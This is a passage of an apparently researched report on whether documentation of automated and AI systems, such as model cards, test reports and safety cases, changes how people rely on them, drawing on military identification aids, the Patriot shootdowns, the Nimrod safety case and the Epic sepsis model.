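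In 2019, engineers from industry and regulators began work on a joint standard for developing and certifying such systems. SAE International calls it ARP6983, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, calls it ED-324. It covers the development process, so its readers are developers and certifiers. Pilots would not read the resulting evidence, just as they do not now read the failure analyses for an autopilot.

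EASA's concept paper divides explanations the same way. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators would get enough information to examine how a model behaves and reconstruct what it did. Crews would get explanations suited to the task and the time available, plus training and instructions for when the system is outside its approved conditions or its output is unreliable.

The crew's part may be harder to write. A manual can list the conditions that put an autothrottle into HOLD, because engineers designed them. A model that finds runways in camera images might fail in some combination of low sun, wet concrete and faded markings that its developers never identified and that a pilot would not recognise as unusual. The crew would then need a procedure for landing without the system and a warning at the time, such as the live confidence display that researchers have tested with pilots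 in icing conditions.

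## Has documentation changed reliance in armed forces and between allies?

In laboratory experiments, people who learned how reliable an automated friend-or-foe aid was relied on it more appropriately, although a warning about one fault made no detectable difference. There is much less evidence from operations. In the best-known accidents, what testers knew about a weapon's faults apparently never reached its crews. There is no public case of one state accepting another's AI because of a record it received.

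### Learning how far to trust a friend-or-foe aid

A soldier who sees a figure in poor light may have seconds to decide whether to fire. Engineers have built rifle-mounted aids that send a laser signal, which triggers a reply from a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet. A reply identifies the figure as a friend, but if there is none, the figure could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

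How much weight a soldier should give the device's silence depends on how often silence means an enemy. Suppose it means an enemy four times in five, and the soldier then glimpses a uniform that is three times as common among friends as among enemies. The odds that the person is an enemy drop from 4:1 to 4:3, so an enemy is still more likely. If silence means an enemy only two times in three, the same glimpse lowers the odds from 2:1 to 2:3, and a friend is more likely. The device looks the same in both cases, so the soldier needs the reliability figure to know which applies.

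Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested the value of that figure in an experiment published in 2009. Twenty-four people did a simulated shooting task with and without an aid whose reliability varied, and half of them were told how reliable it was. The researchers measured reliance by how far each person's criterion (how suspicious they had to be before firing) moved when they had the aid. Signal detection theory gives the best criterion for each level of reliability, so the researchers could identify over-reliance and under-reliance. People who were told the reliability adjusted their criterion more appropriately than those who had to work it out.

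*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises this and related work for Canada's defence research agency. Participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability themselves. Their trust in the aid correlated with their reliance on it, but their beliefs about its reliability did not predict reliance well. Even so, disclosing the aid's reliability worked better here than disclosing accuracy figures did in Yin and colleagues' speed-dating study, probably because the figure given to the soldier helps to interpret a particular signal.

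Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson then varied how the aid presented its reliability. According to Bryant, people relied on it more appropriately when the reliability was part of the identification signal than when it appeared separately. They were also better at telling friends from enemies when the display used a graphic that faded as reliability fell.

### When a warning did not help

Disclosure failed when the aid's information was delayed. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) tested a handheld map that marked friendly soldiers with blue dots. In their first experiment, 24 volunteers from the research agency and local universities hit more enemies and shot fewer friends with the map than without it. In the second, another 24 volunteers used the map in four blocks of trials. The dots were up to date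 in the first and last blocks but ten seconds old in the middle two.

Participants shot significantly more friends when the dots lagged, whether or not they knew about the delay, and the difference between those two conditions was negligible. They hit over 90% of enemies throughout. The delay seems to have made them more willing to fire at anyone, probably because a friend with no dot beside him looked like an enemy.

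A ten-second delay is hard to correct for. A soldier walking at 1.5 metres a second is 15 metres from his dot on the map, so the shooter has to remember where the figure was ten seconds earlier and check for a dot there. Trusting the map less would have been simpler, but the briefing discouraged hesitation. It described an imminent attack on an orphanage, because people in pilot studies had been too cautious for fear of shooting friendly soldiers.

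The experiment doesn't prove that the warning was useless, because the warned block always came after the unwarned one, and participants may have already noticed the delay or settled into a habit. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since performance recovered in the final block. The delay was also shorter than in real tracking systems, which typically lagged by several minutes at the time.

### Soldiers and biased detectors

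Most of these volunteers were not soldiers, but Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017) tested 28 soldiers in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*. The soldiers worked in a virtual environment, by day and by night, with a detector that highlighted possible targets. In some conditions the detector was more likely to highlight hostile figures, in others friendly ones, and in others it had no such bias.

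The detector helped soldiers find targets, especially at night. When it was biased towards one identity, soldiers became more likely to judge highlighted targets to have that identity, but not by as much as they should have. This is a form of under-reliance, since a highlight from a detector that mostly finds enemies is evidence that the figure is an enemy. Reiner and colleagues suggest that telling operators about a known bias may help them identify targets.

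Hollands told Motherboard, in *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, that participants who knew of the bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. The article's conclusion that soldiers shot better with this information goes further than the quotation. Soldiers who identify more targets as hostile catch more enemies but also put more friends at risk. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the mix of people in front of the soldier, so a detector tuned for a battlefield might do harm at a checkpoint full of civilians.

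The West Point cadets in the aircraft experiment by Kahn and colleagues also responded to a statement about testing, whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst. They were already more wary of AI than the civilians. More civilians agreed than disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while more cadets disagreed than agreed. The cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of aircraft in practice, compared with 52% for the civilians, who did barely better than chance. People who are good at the task should change fewer answers when the advice is right only half the time. The size of the cadets' response is uncertain because the paper's summary table gives an overall switching rate of 14%, about twice the rates in its text.

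The Canadian programme had also planned a field trial, but the agency dropped it. Bryant explored Bold Quest Plus, a two-week exercise at a Florida air base in July 2008, as a possible setting. Researchers couldn't measure the relevant decisions there because the forward air controllers, who were key decision makers in identifying targets, took part as organisers and produced no data. Commanders run exercises for training and were reluctant to rearrange them for the comparisons an experiment needs.

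### What the Patriot crews had not learned

The Patriot is an American air-defence missile system whose computer classifies the objects on its radar and can engage them automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three aircrew. Horowitz and Kahn describe how an error by an automated aid began a chain of human and machine failures, which the units' practice of defaulting to automatic settings made worse.

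The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot system's computer had mistaken the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for that category were too broad, and the Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment did not identify it as friendly. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and believed they were defending themselves. Their training had focused on generic threats and had not taught them to recognise false alarms.

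Some people in the US military already knew about these weaknesses. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the friend-or-foe system had performed very poorly and that many training exercises had shown the same problem. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades and whose account Horowitz and Kahn cite, wrote that operational tests had also revealed misclassified tracks. He said that software upgrades did not properly fix the fault and that information about it was not included in training or doctrine. The task force also reported that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

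An error rate from the tests, on its own, might have done little to change what the crews did. The task force compared about 41,000 coalition sorties with nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the computer had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, there would have been about four false missiles for nine real ones. A crew that knew this would still have had only a minute to decide whether a track was a real missile, and might have died if it guessed wrong. Crews needed to know what a false track looked like on the screen, or to have settings that gave them more time.

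The second shootdown also suggests that general awareness of a fault is not enough to prevent another accident. It happened ten days after the first, when Patriot crews had presumably heard about the Tornado. It involved a different error, the false detection of a ballistic missile. The task force recommended more operator control, which would require changes to software and displays as well as training.

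### Who receives the records that armed forces now require

Armed forces now require more documentation of AI, but most of it goes to assessors. The UK's main directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (November 2024), requires project teams to assess and record the risks of an AI system throughout its life. It also makes a named senior officer in each major part of the defence ministry responsible for oversight. One of the ethical principles it builds on is that the people concerned should understand a system and its outputs well enough for their role. Operators are therefore likely to see the results of an assessment in their training and procedures, and seldom to read the assessment itself.

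The American rules are more scattered. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023, requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Some of these weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive also requires that operators' controls be understandable and show the system's status. But it applies only to weapons, so it does not cover a planning tool or a chatbot that summarises intelligence.

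Congress used the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 to order a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon buys, covering supply-chain risks such as poisoned training data. The act also ordered a team to develop a common way of assessing models, due by June 2027. These measures could give buyers better provenance information, though soldiers are unlikely to see it.

Vendors have resisted some provenance requirements. The US Army planned to ask them for AI bills of materials, but companies feared exposing their intellectual property. In 2024 an Army official instead described a simpler summary card, like a baseball card, that would state an algorithm's purpose and how well it performed. A commander might well find this more useful than a list of components, but a security team couldn't use it to trace a compromised dataset.

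Other decisions have reduced the independent evidence behind such records. In May 2025 the defense secretary cut the office that oversees operational testing to fewer than 50 staff. A January 2026 strategy memorandum created a board that could waive requirements not set by law, including some for testing and certification, to field AI faster. If less independent testing is done, a card can be complete and still contain little more than the vendor's own figures.

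Legal reviews also depend on tests. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. In *AI, the Box, and the Black* (Lieber Institute, 2026), William Boothby, a former senior legal officer in the Royal Air Force, explains how such a review would work for AI. Testers report to a legal reviewer, who assesses the weapon for its intended use. The state then issues the weapon with any limits set out in the review or in a concept-of-use document.

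| Record | Main readers | What normally reaches the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Test report | Weapons reviewers and procurement officials | Little, except through training |
| Legal weapons review | Officials who decide whether to acquire the weapon | Restrictions on its use |
| Concept-of-use document | Commanders and their units | Approved tasks and conditions |
| Risk records under JSP 936 | Project teams and responsible senior officers | Procedures and training |
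| Supply-chain records | Buyers and security staff | Nothing |

According to Boothby, commanders may assume that a weapon the state has issued is lawful to use within those limits. A review can therefore change reliance even if no commander reads it, because it gives official permission to use the system. This arrangement is similar to aviation's and has the same weakness, which is that commanders cannot easily discover what the testers missed.

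Tests could miss a lot. Boothby wants testers to have a complete list of the factors that can make an AI system perform badly, and to test for all of them. Nobody can compile such a list for a system whose failures come from patterns it has learned. Boothby also says a system might give the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons, and later apply the same logic with disastrous results.

The reviewer considers only the intended circumstances of use, so a change in those circumstances calls for fresh legal advice. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why with a model that learned to find flooded buildings in images of Houston. It would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape is different. A unit that moved a target detector from desert to forest would face the same problem as the hospital with the pneumonia model.

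Probasco and colleagues advise commanders to ask what a decision aid is for, whether its training data support its conclusions, and how its operators understand its output. These questions are fairly easy to answer for a narrow tool, such as one that works out which areas a sniper could see. They are much harder for a general chatbot that identifies units, searches literature and proposes plans, because no test report can cover everything a user might ask. Headquarters have used earlier planning models despite poor evidence for them. Probasco and colleagues cite research that found that, apart from models based on physics, few tactical or operational models had ever been properly validated.

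*AI on the Frontline* (Kreps 2025) describes units that adopt commercial or open-source AI without formal procurement. These tools have no military record, nobody has tested them for the unit's purpose, and commanders may not know that anyone is using them. Kreps recommends offering approved alternatives for common tasks, which would probably help more than asking soldiers to document unauthorized software.

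### What allies cannot show each other

An ally assessing a partner's system needs much the same evidence as a domestic assessor, but classification, export law and commercial secrecy restrict what it can see.

Classification creates a conflict because the page of documentation most useful to an allied operator would also be the one an enemy would most want. That page would list the conditions in which a detector misses vehicles, such as under a certain kind of netting or at a certain angle of the sun.

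The US International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover technical data as well as weapons, including information needed to operate, test or maintain a military item. A detailed test report may therefore need a licence before an ally can receive it, and the ally generally needs permission to pass it to a third country. This makes sharing particularly difficult in large coalitions. Since September 2024 an exemption has eased much of the trade with Australia and the United Kingdom, the United States' partners in the AUKUS pact, but it excludes some sensitive technologies.

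Commercial secrecy can limit sharing between two governments even when both are willing. If a company owns the training data or the model's weights, its government customer may have no right to hand them over.

Allies can respond differently to the same AI output. NATO officials at the Sigonella air station in Sicily acknowledged to Kreps that members apply different confidence thresholds and rules to their AI systems. Kreps imagines two allied teams watching the same surveillance feed. One fires as soon as the system recommends it, while the other waits for a human review. As a result, the teams miss the chance to strike together and waste fuel and surveillance flights.

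### Substitutes for the full record

Kreps proposes common rules for acting on a system's confidence. Units could act at once on high-confidence identifications, send medium-confidence ones to a person, and collect more information on low-confidence ones.

Common confidence thresholds would work only if the same score meant the same accuracy in each ally's model. Suppose two allied models each make 100 identifications with a stated confidence of 90%. The first is right 90 times and the second 70 times. A rule that allowed immediate action at 90% would lead to 10 errors with the first model and 30 with the second, even if both units followed it exactly. Allies would therefore need to share at least their test results on how often each model is right at each level of confidence, which would reveal much less than sharing the training data.

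NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began developing a certification standard for responsible AI in February 2023, and the alliance's revised AI strategy of July 2024 called for a shared network for testing and evaluation. A certificate could spare a small member from repeating tests that it lacks the staff and data to run. It would be less useful for judging whether a system works on that member's terrain and against the vehicles its forces expect to face.

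An ally could answer that question without seeing the owner's data. It could collect images of its own terrain and vehicles, have the owner run the model on them, and receive only the answers. If the images were also secret, both sides could bring their material to a secure laboratory that released only the error rates. The ally would learn how often the system failed in the conditions it cared about, but not why. It would need a new test whenever the model or the conditions changed.

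Joint exercises can be used to compare people as well as models. Kreps suggests giving several units identical inputs and comparing their responses. This would measure reliance itself, which a certificate cannot do. If the organisers planted some errors, they could also identify a unit that accepted every recommendation, including the wrong ones. But exercises need to be designed for this purpose, as the Canadian researchers found at Bold Quest Plus. Kreps also warns that results can overstate readiness when an exercise lacks the stress and unpredictability of facing a real enemy.

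Kreps also proposes attaching a short record to every AI recommendation, listing the time, model version, threshold and supporting evidence. Its main purpose is to let commanders and investigators reconstruct a decision afterwards. An ally could also use it to notice that a partner's recommendation came from an outdated model, if someone had time to check. Alliance members would all have to use the same format, and some might still remove the evidence field before sharing the record.

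### Has a shared record ever led to acceptance?

No public case appears to show a state accepting another's military AI because of a model card, provenance record or test report. Governments rarely publish the evidence behind these decisions, so such a case could exist in secret. The public examples of acceptance seem to have had other causes.

The clearest example is NATO's purchase of a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System in March 2025. NATO acquired the system only six months after setting out its requirement. In its announcement, NATO stressed that speed and the system's value to commanders. Members may well have seen test results privately, but they also knew that American forces already used Maven.

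In a British trial in April 2023, the AUKUS partners (Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States) exchanged AI models and retrained them in flight to detect military targets. The three countries had shared intelligence for decades and tested the models together, so documents were probably not what persuaded them. Other allies have also tried AI tools together. Kreps describes a decision aid called ConductorOS, which allied forces used at Exercise Talisman Sabre in 2025, but using a system in a trial does not show that forces would depend on it in war.

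Allies have accepted important software even when its owner openly withheld the details. In 2009 the United States said it would not give the F-35 fighter's source code to any of the countries helping to develop it, but they still bought the aircraft. Their pilots could fly it and their officials took part in the programme, which gave them grounds for confidence that an outsider with the same documents would lack. They also had few alternatives, so their purchases are weak evidence of trust.

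Under a long-standing agreement, a NATO member buying ordinary equipment made in another member country can rely on that country's inspectors to verify its quality. This works partly because a shell or an engine stays the same after inspection, whereas military AI may change. Ukraine's Delta system, which Kreps says began under NATO sponsorship, received wartime software updates within days, so an ally with a certificate for one version could soon be relying on another that nobody outside Ukraine had tested.

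## When does documentation create false confidence?

Missing sections are the most common fault in model cards, but readers can see that they are missing. A complete record can do more harm if it is false, or if it is true only of a different version, group of patients or question. In the best-documented cases, the people who relied on a misleading document were mostly assessors approving or buying a system. It is less certain that operators rely on a system more just because a document exists.

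### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a very hot air pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not get to. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, it is at least as likely as not that no component had failed. The fuel probably overflowed from a valve during mid-air refuelling, and both the valve and the pipe were working as designed.

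The Nimrod had a safety case, completed the year before. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared it with a Ministry of Defence team, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser, according to an extract from the official inquiry in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the inquiry's finding that the work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000. The safety case was meant to find hazards like this one, but several of its statements about the danger were wrong.

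| Statement in the safety case | Actual condition |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
| The hot air pipe was in use only while the engines started | The pipe was routinely in use throughout flight |
| Insulation kept the pipe's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some sections of pipe had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight |

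Aircrew and mechanics could have corrected these errors, but nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. It was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site. The safety case was therefore unlikely to change how much crews trusted the aircraft. It misled the people who could have ordered a repair, because an assessor who believed the area had fire suppression had less reason to ask how a fire might start there.

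Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod inquiry, called the result "paper safety". Everyone involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a record of what they already knew. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. 40% of the hazards were still open at the time, which should have worried even a reader who knew nothing about aircraft.

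Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long, obscure documents, partly to justify their invoices, and auditors checked the process instead of the reasoning. An earlier inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, had heard similar criticisms of railway safety cases.

The danger came from design decisions made from the 1960s onwards, not from the safety case, and the RAF would presumably have kept flying the Nimrod without one. The safety case did harm mainly because it was a missed opportunity to find the fault. Haddon-Cave went further, saying that safety cases had lulled people into a false sense of security. This is plausible, but one accident can't show whether assessors would have been more careful without the document.

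### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic's documentation reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) explains that AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a patient who has the condition than to one who does not. A model that guesses would have an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUROC of 1.

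Suppose two patients with sepsis score 8 and 4, and three without it score 6, 3 and 2. There are six ways to pair a patient with sepsis with one without it. The patient with sepsis scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. This does not mean that 83% of alerts are correct, because that share also depends on how rare sepsis is and on the score that triggers an alert.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. As mentioned earlier, the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. Of the patients it flagged, about 12% had sepsis, and only 183, or about one in 38, had sepsis and had not already received timely antibiotics.

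Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from different definitions. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore be counted as correct for flagging cases that clinicians had already spotted. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. But a hospital buys a sepsis alert to find patients its staff have missed, and the information sheet did not show how well the model did that.

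Other hospitals had results similar to Michigan's. Patel and colleagues combined results from 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Even the best site reached only 0.72, which is below Epic's range. Epic's models for readmission and end-of-life care also performed worse than its documentation indicated, but its model for detecting deterioration nearly matched the documented figure (0.79 against 0.80). Some vendor figures are therefore accurate, but a hospital can't tell which ones from the documentation.

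Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own patients' records. In Epic's internal tests, it had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems, and this time the results were consistent with the developer's figures.

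| Health system | AUROC | Alert score that caught 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. But at MetroHealth, which had the highest AUROC, four in five flagged patients did not have sepsis. The right alert score also varied so much between sites that Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had used Emory's.

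These figures exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available. The researchers left them out on Epic's advice. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there instead of 60%.

The AUROCs in the table also depend on how cases are counted. They treat each hospital visit as one case, although the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When the researchers judged every score separately, by whether sepsis followed during the stay, Emory's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.76. Many studies report only the per-visit figure, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). Both figures are correct, but the per-score figure better reflects the situation of a nurse deciding whether to act on the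 latest score.

### The Texas settlement

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells generative AI software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000, where a hallucination is an incorrect or misleading statement by the AI. According to the Texas Attorney General's settlement announcement (2024), the state investigated and concluded that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals.

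No court ruled on whether the claim was false. Pieces denied wrongdoing, maintained that its figures were accurate and paid no penalty, as Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports. The state's announcement did not give a corrected error rate or show whether the advertised rate had led clinicians to check the summaries less carefully.

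Hospitals could hardly have confirmed such a figure themselves. A tester who reads n summaries and finds no severe errors can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. If the advertised rate was per summary, confirming it would take about 300,000 summaries without a severe error. Reading them at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours.

Disproving the claim would have been much easier. If it were true, a hospital that read 1,000 summaries would have had only about a 1% chance of finding a severe error, so finding one would have been a good reason to question the vendor. A small local check can expose a badly exaggerated claim, as long as the vendor has defined "severe".

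The settlement addressed that problem by requiring more documentation. Until 2029, Pieces must state its performance measures clearly and disclose known or reasonably knowable harms and misuses (Rangel, 2024, *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*). It must also either explain how it calculated its figures or hire an independent auditor (Fox, *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*). An auditor would give hospitals better evidence, because the company would write the explanation itself.

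### Records that go out of date

An accurate record can soon become misleading. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), researchers used past data to set an AI system's threshold, the score above which it recommends calling a woman back for more tests. They then ran the system on new patients at two screening services. In the first weeks, it recommended recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, two to three times the rates of the first human readers. The researchers reviewed the results after about two weeks and changed the threshold, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

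The system's AUROC was 0.98 in both the past data and live use, because AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients and does not depend on the threshold. A model card that gave only this figure would have remained accurate while the system recommended far too many recalls.

A model's output can change when the equipment around it changes. In a British study by de Vries and colleagues (2023), a breast-screening AI's recall rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography machines. A 2026 audit, *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, identifies the software version responsible and suggests that such a change could easily go unnoticed. It followed 26 machines from the same manufacturer in one medical physics department and found between two and six software versions in use at any one time. If a test report had named only the make of machine, a hospital could not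 have known from it which of its machines the results covered.

Some updates cause no trouble. In *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* (2025), some models for diagnosing breast cancer from ultrasound performed well with new imaging software, while others did poorly. An update to the model itself can also improve it, and an old report would then encourage under-reliance.

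It is hard to tell how common the problem is. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) cites research in which performance declined over time in 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs, but warns that this is not an estimate of how many clinical tools will get worse.

Hospitals can also mistakenly apply a new version's record to an older version they still use. In August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations still used Epic's first sepsis model. If their staff hear that outside researchers have confirmed Epic's figures, they may not realise that the good results are for the second version.

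### Wrong and empty information

Barg-Walkow and Rogers directly tested the effect of wrong reliability information in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use of Automation* (2016). People worked with an automated aid that was right 75% of the time. The researchers told some of them it was 60% reliable, others 75% and others 90%. One experiment lasted two days and another lasted four.

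At first, participants expected the reliability they had read about. Those who had read the inflated figure judged the aid accurately after the first day, while those who had read 60% underestimated it throughout. However, the groups used the aid about as much as each other. These results are broadly consistent with Yin and colleagues' speed-dating experiments, and just as hard to apply where users seldom find out whether a system was right.

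A document with no useful content might also reassure people. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) found a similar effect when they asked people at a photocopier to let someone else go first. When the request was to copy five pages, 60% agreed if they heard no reason, 93% if they heard the empty reason "because I have to make copies", and 94% if they heard that the person was in a rush. When the request was for 20 pages, 24% agreed with or without the empty reason.

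Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested for this effect in software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and a third saw explanations that contained no information. People trusted the system about as much with the empty explanations as with the real ones. But each group had only about ten people, so the study could easily have missed a difference. It also measured trust rather than reliance.

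In the aircraft and deception-detection experiments described earlier, people relied more on a machine after reading a bare statement about extensive testing or an accuracy figure of only 50%. This is some evidence that an uninformative statement can increase reliance, though the effect may be small or depend on the wording. The photocopier result suggests the effect could also disappear when people have more to lose.

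None of these experiments used a full model card or test report. A direct test would give one group of clinicians a real card, a second group a card with the same headings and logo but no useful information, and a third group no card. If the second group followed wrong AI advice more often than the third, the card's presence would be the likely cause.

### Independent tests and expiry dates

Independent testing has the best record of exposing misleading figures. The 2021 Michigan study revealed a problem with Epic's sepsis model that its information sheet did not, and Epic's second version addressed several of the criticisms. Epic might have improved the model anyway, but the outside results at least gave hospitals a reason to demand improvements. But the study appeared three years after the model's release, and many hospitals were still using the original version four years after the study.

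Repeated testing may work faster. In Moscow, tests of an AI system for reading mammograms found that it did not meet requirements for labelling and displaying its results. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (2025) attributes later improvements in accuracy and stability to continued testing and monitoring. The paper did not compare the system with a similar product without such testing, so some of the improvement could have come from ordinary development.

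An independent reviewer also has to be competent and willing to object. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, but the Military Aviation Authority lists the failure of independent scrutiny among the safety case's faults.

Expiry dates have much less evidence behind them. *PRIME 2.0* (2025), a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends repeating all pre-deployment tests whenever a developer refines a model. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* (2026) proposes reassessing performance claims after retraining, a new threshold or a change in how data enters the system. Both proposals are sensible, but neither comes with a trial showing that expired records make people more careful.

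The mammography cases suggest that a record should expire after certain events as well as on a set date. An annual expiry date would have been far too late for the screening services that had to change their threshold after two weeks, yet one version of the machine software in the audited department stayed in use for ten years. It would make more sense for a record to lapse when the model, threshold or equipment changes, with a calendar date to catch gradual changes in patients. Somebody would still have to notice the change, or software would have to check for it, as in Oke's untested design.

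### Incident records and safety cases written to be challenged

Incident records show what happened in use, so they can correct claims that developers made before deployment. They work only if people report problems and someone reads the reports. According to *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026), adverse event reports are probably not enough, because people typically report few of the problems they have with medical devices. The Nimrod's records did list about 30 leaks from fuel couplings in 1988 alone, but the safety case still described such leaks as improbable.

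Hospitals can look for errors instead of waiting for reports. The same paper suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that an AI has passed as normal. The sample has to be fairly large, because if one in 200 of those X-rays actually showed disease, a check of 100 would find no errors about 60% of the time, and the hospital might wrongly take this as proof that the system was safe.

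To prevent bad safety cases, Haddon-Cave wanted to change who writes them and why. He still considers safety cases invaluable, but recommended renaming them "risk cases" so that writers would look for dangers instead of arguing that a system was safe. The armed forces would write them in-house, keep them short and give operators and mechanics a major role. The Military Aviation Authority, which the government created after the inquiry, says there must also be someone with the skill to challenge a safety case's claims and assumptions.

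These recommendations rest on accident investigations and professional judgement, and the little evidence about their effects is not very encouraging. The authority's manual reports that, years after the inquiry, safety cases were still all too often collections of evidence with no clear argument connecting it, and that the authority's auditors found a poor understanding of how to develop and use them. Researchers could test the value of a challenger by planting a false claim in a safety case, such as a fire suppression system that does not exist, and counting how many reviewers ask to see the system.

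## Which ways of delivering documentation change decisions?

An accurate record can improve a decision only if the person deciding can tell when the record applies. The most promising delivery methods show people which cases to doubt, either as they decide or through practice beforehand. The evidence for these methods is uneven. Many of the experiments used lay people, and none compared people who had a standard model card with people who had no record.

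### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) used a simulated AI that made most of its errors on two difficult types of case. Each participant saw 30 cases. The AI was right in 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, two of the five cases of one difficult type, and one of the five cases of the other, which is 73% overall.

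Imagine someone who would get 80% of each type right without help.

| What the person does | Correct answers out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Follows the AI every time | 19 + 2 + 1 = 22 |
| Ignores the AI every time | 16 + 4 + 4 = 24 |
| Follows the AI on ordinary cases only | 19 + 4 + 4 = 27 |

If this person knew only the overall figure of 73%, they would sensibly ignore the AI and get 24 answers right. To get 27 right, they would need to know in which cases to doubt the AI.

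### Describing where a model fails

Cabrera and colleagues tested whether people would use information about an AI's accuracy on specific types of cases. They had 225 online workers detect fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. One group worked alone. A second group saw the AI's answers and read that it was 90% accurate, which was an exaggeration. A third group saw the same answers and accuracy claim, but whenever a difficult type of case appeared, they also saw a short description of the AI's accuracy on that type.

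On the reviews and the birds, people with the descriptions did better than people working alone. They did no better on the satellite images, where people were already right about 90% of the time. They did not significantly outperform people who had the AI and the single figure on any of the three tasks, although a moderate gain could easily have gone undetected with groups of about 23.

The descriptions helped most clearly with two woodpecker species that the AI often confused. Participants who saw only the AI's answers did worse than those with no AI, but those who also saw the descriptions did not.

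For the hotel reviews, the descriptions covered reviews that were very short or had more than three exclamation marks, and they did not significantly change accuracy on those reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants knew the AI was probably wrong but not whether to override it. When there are only two possible answers, reversing an AI that is right 20% of the time gives the correct answer 80% of the time. People working alone were right on only 56% of reviews, so they would have done better to reverse the AI's answer than to use their own judgment. Adding an instruction to do so to the descriptions might have improved accuracy.

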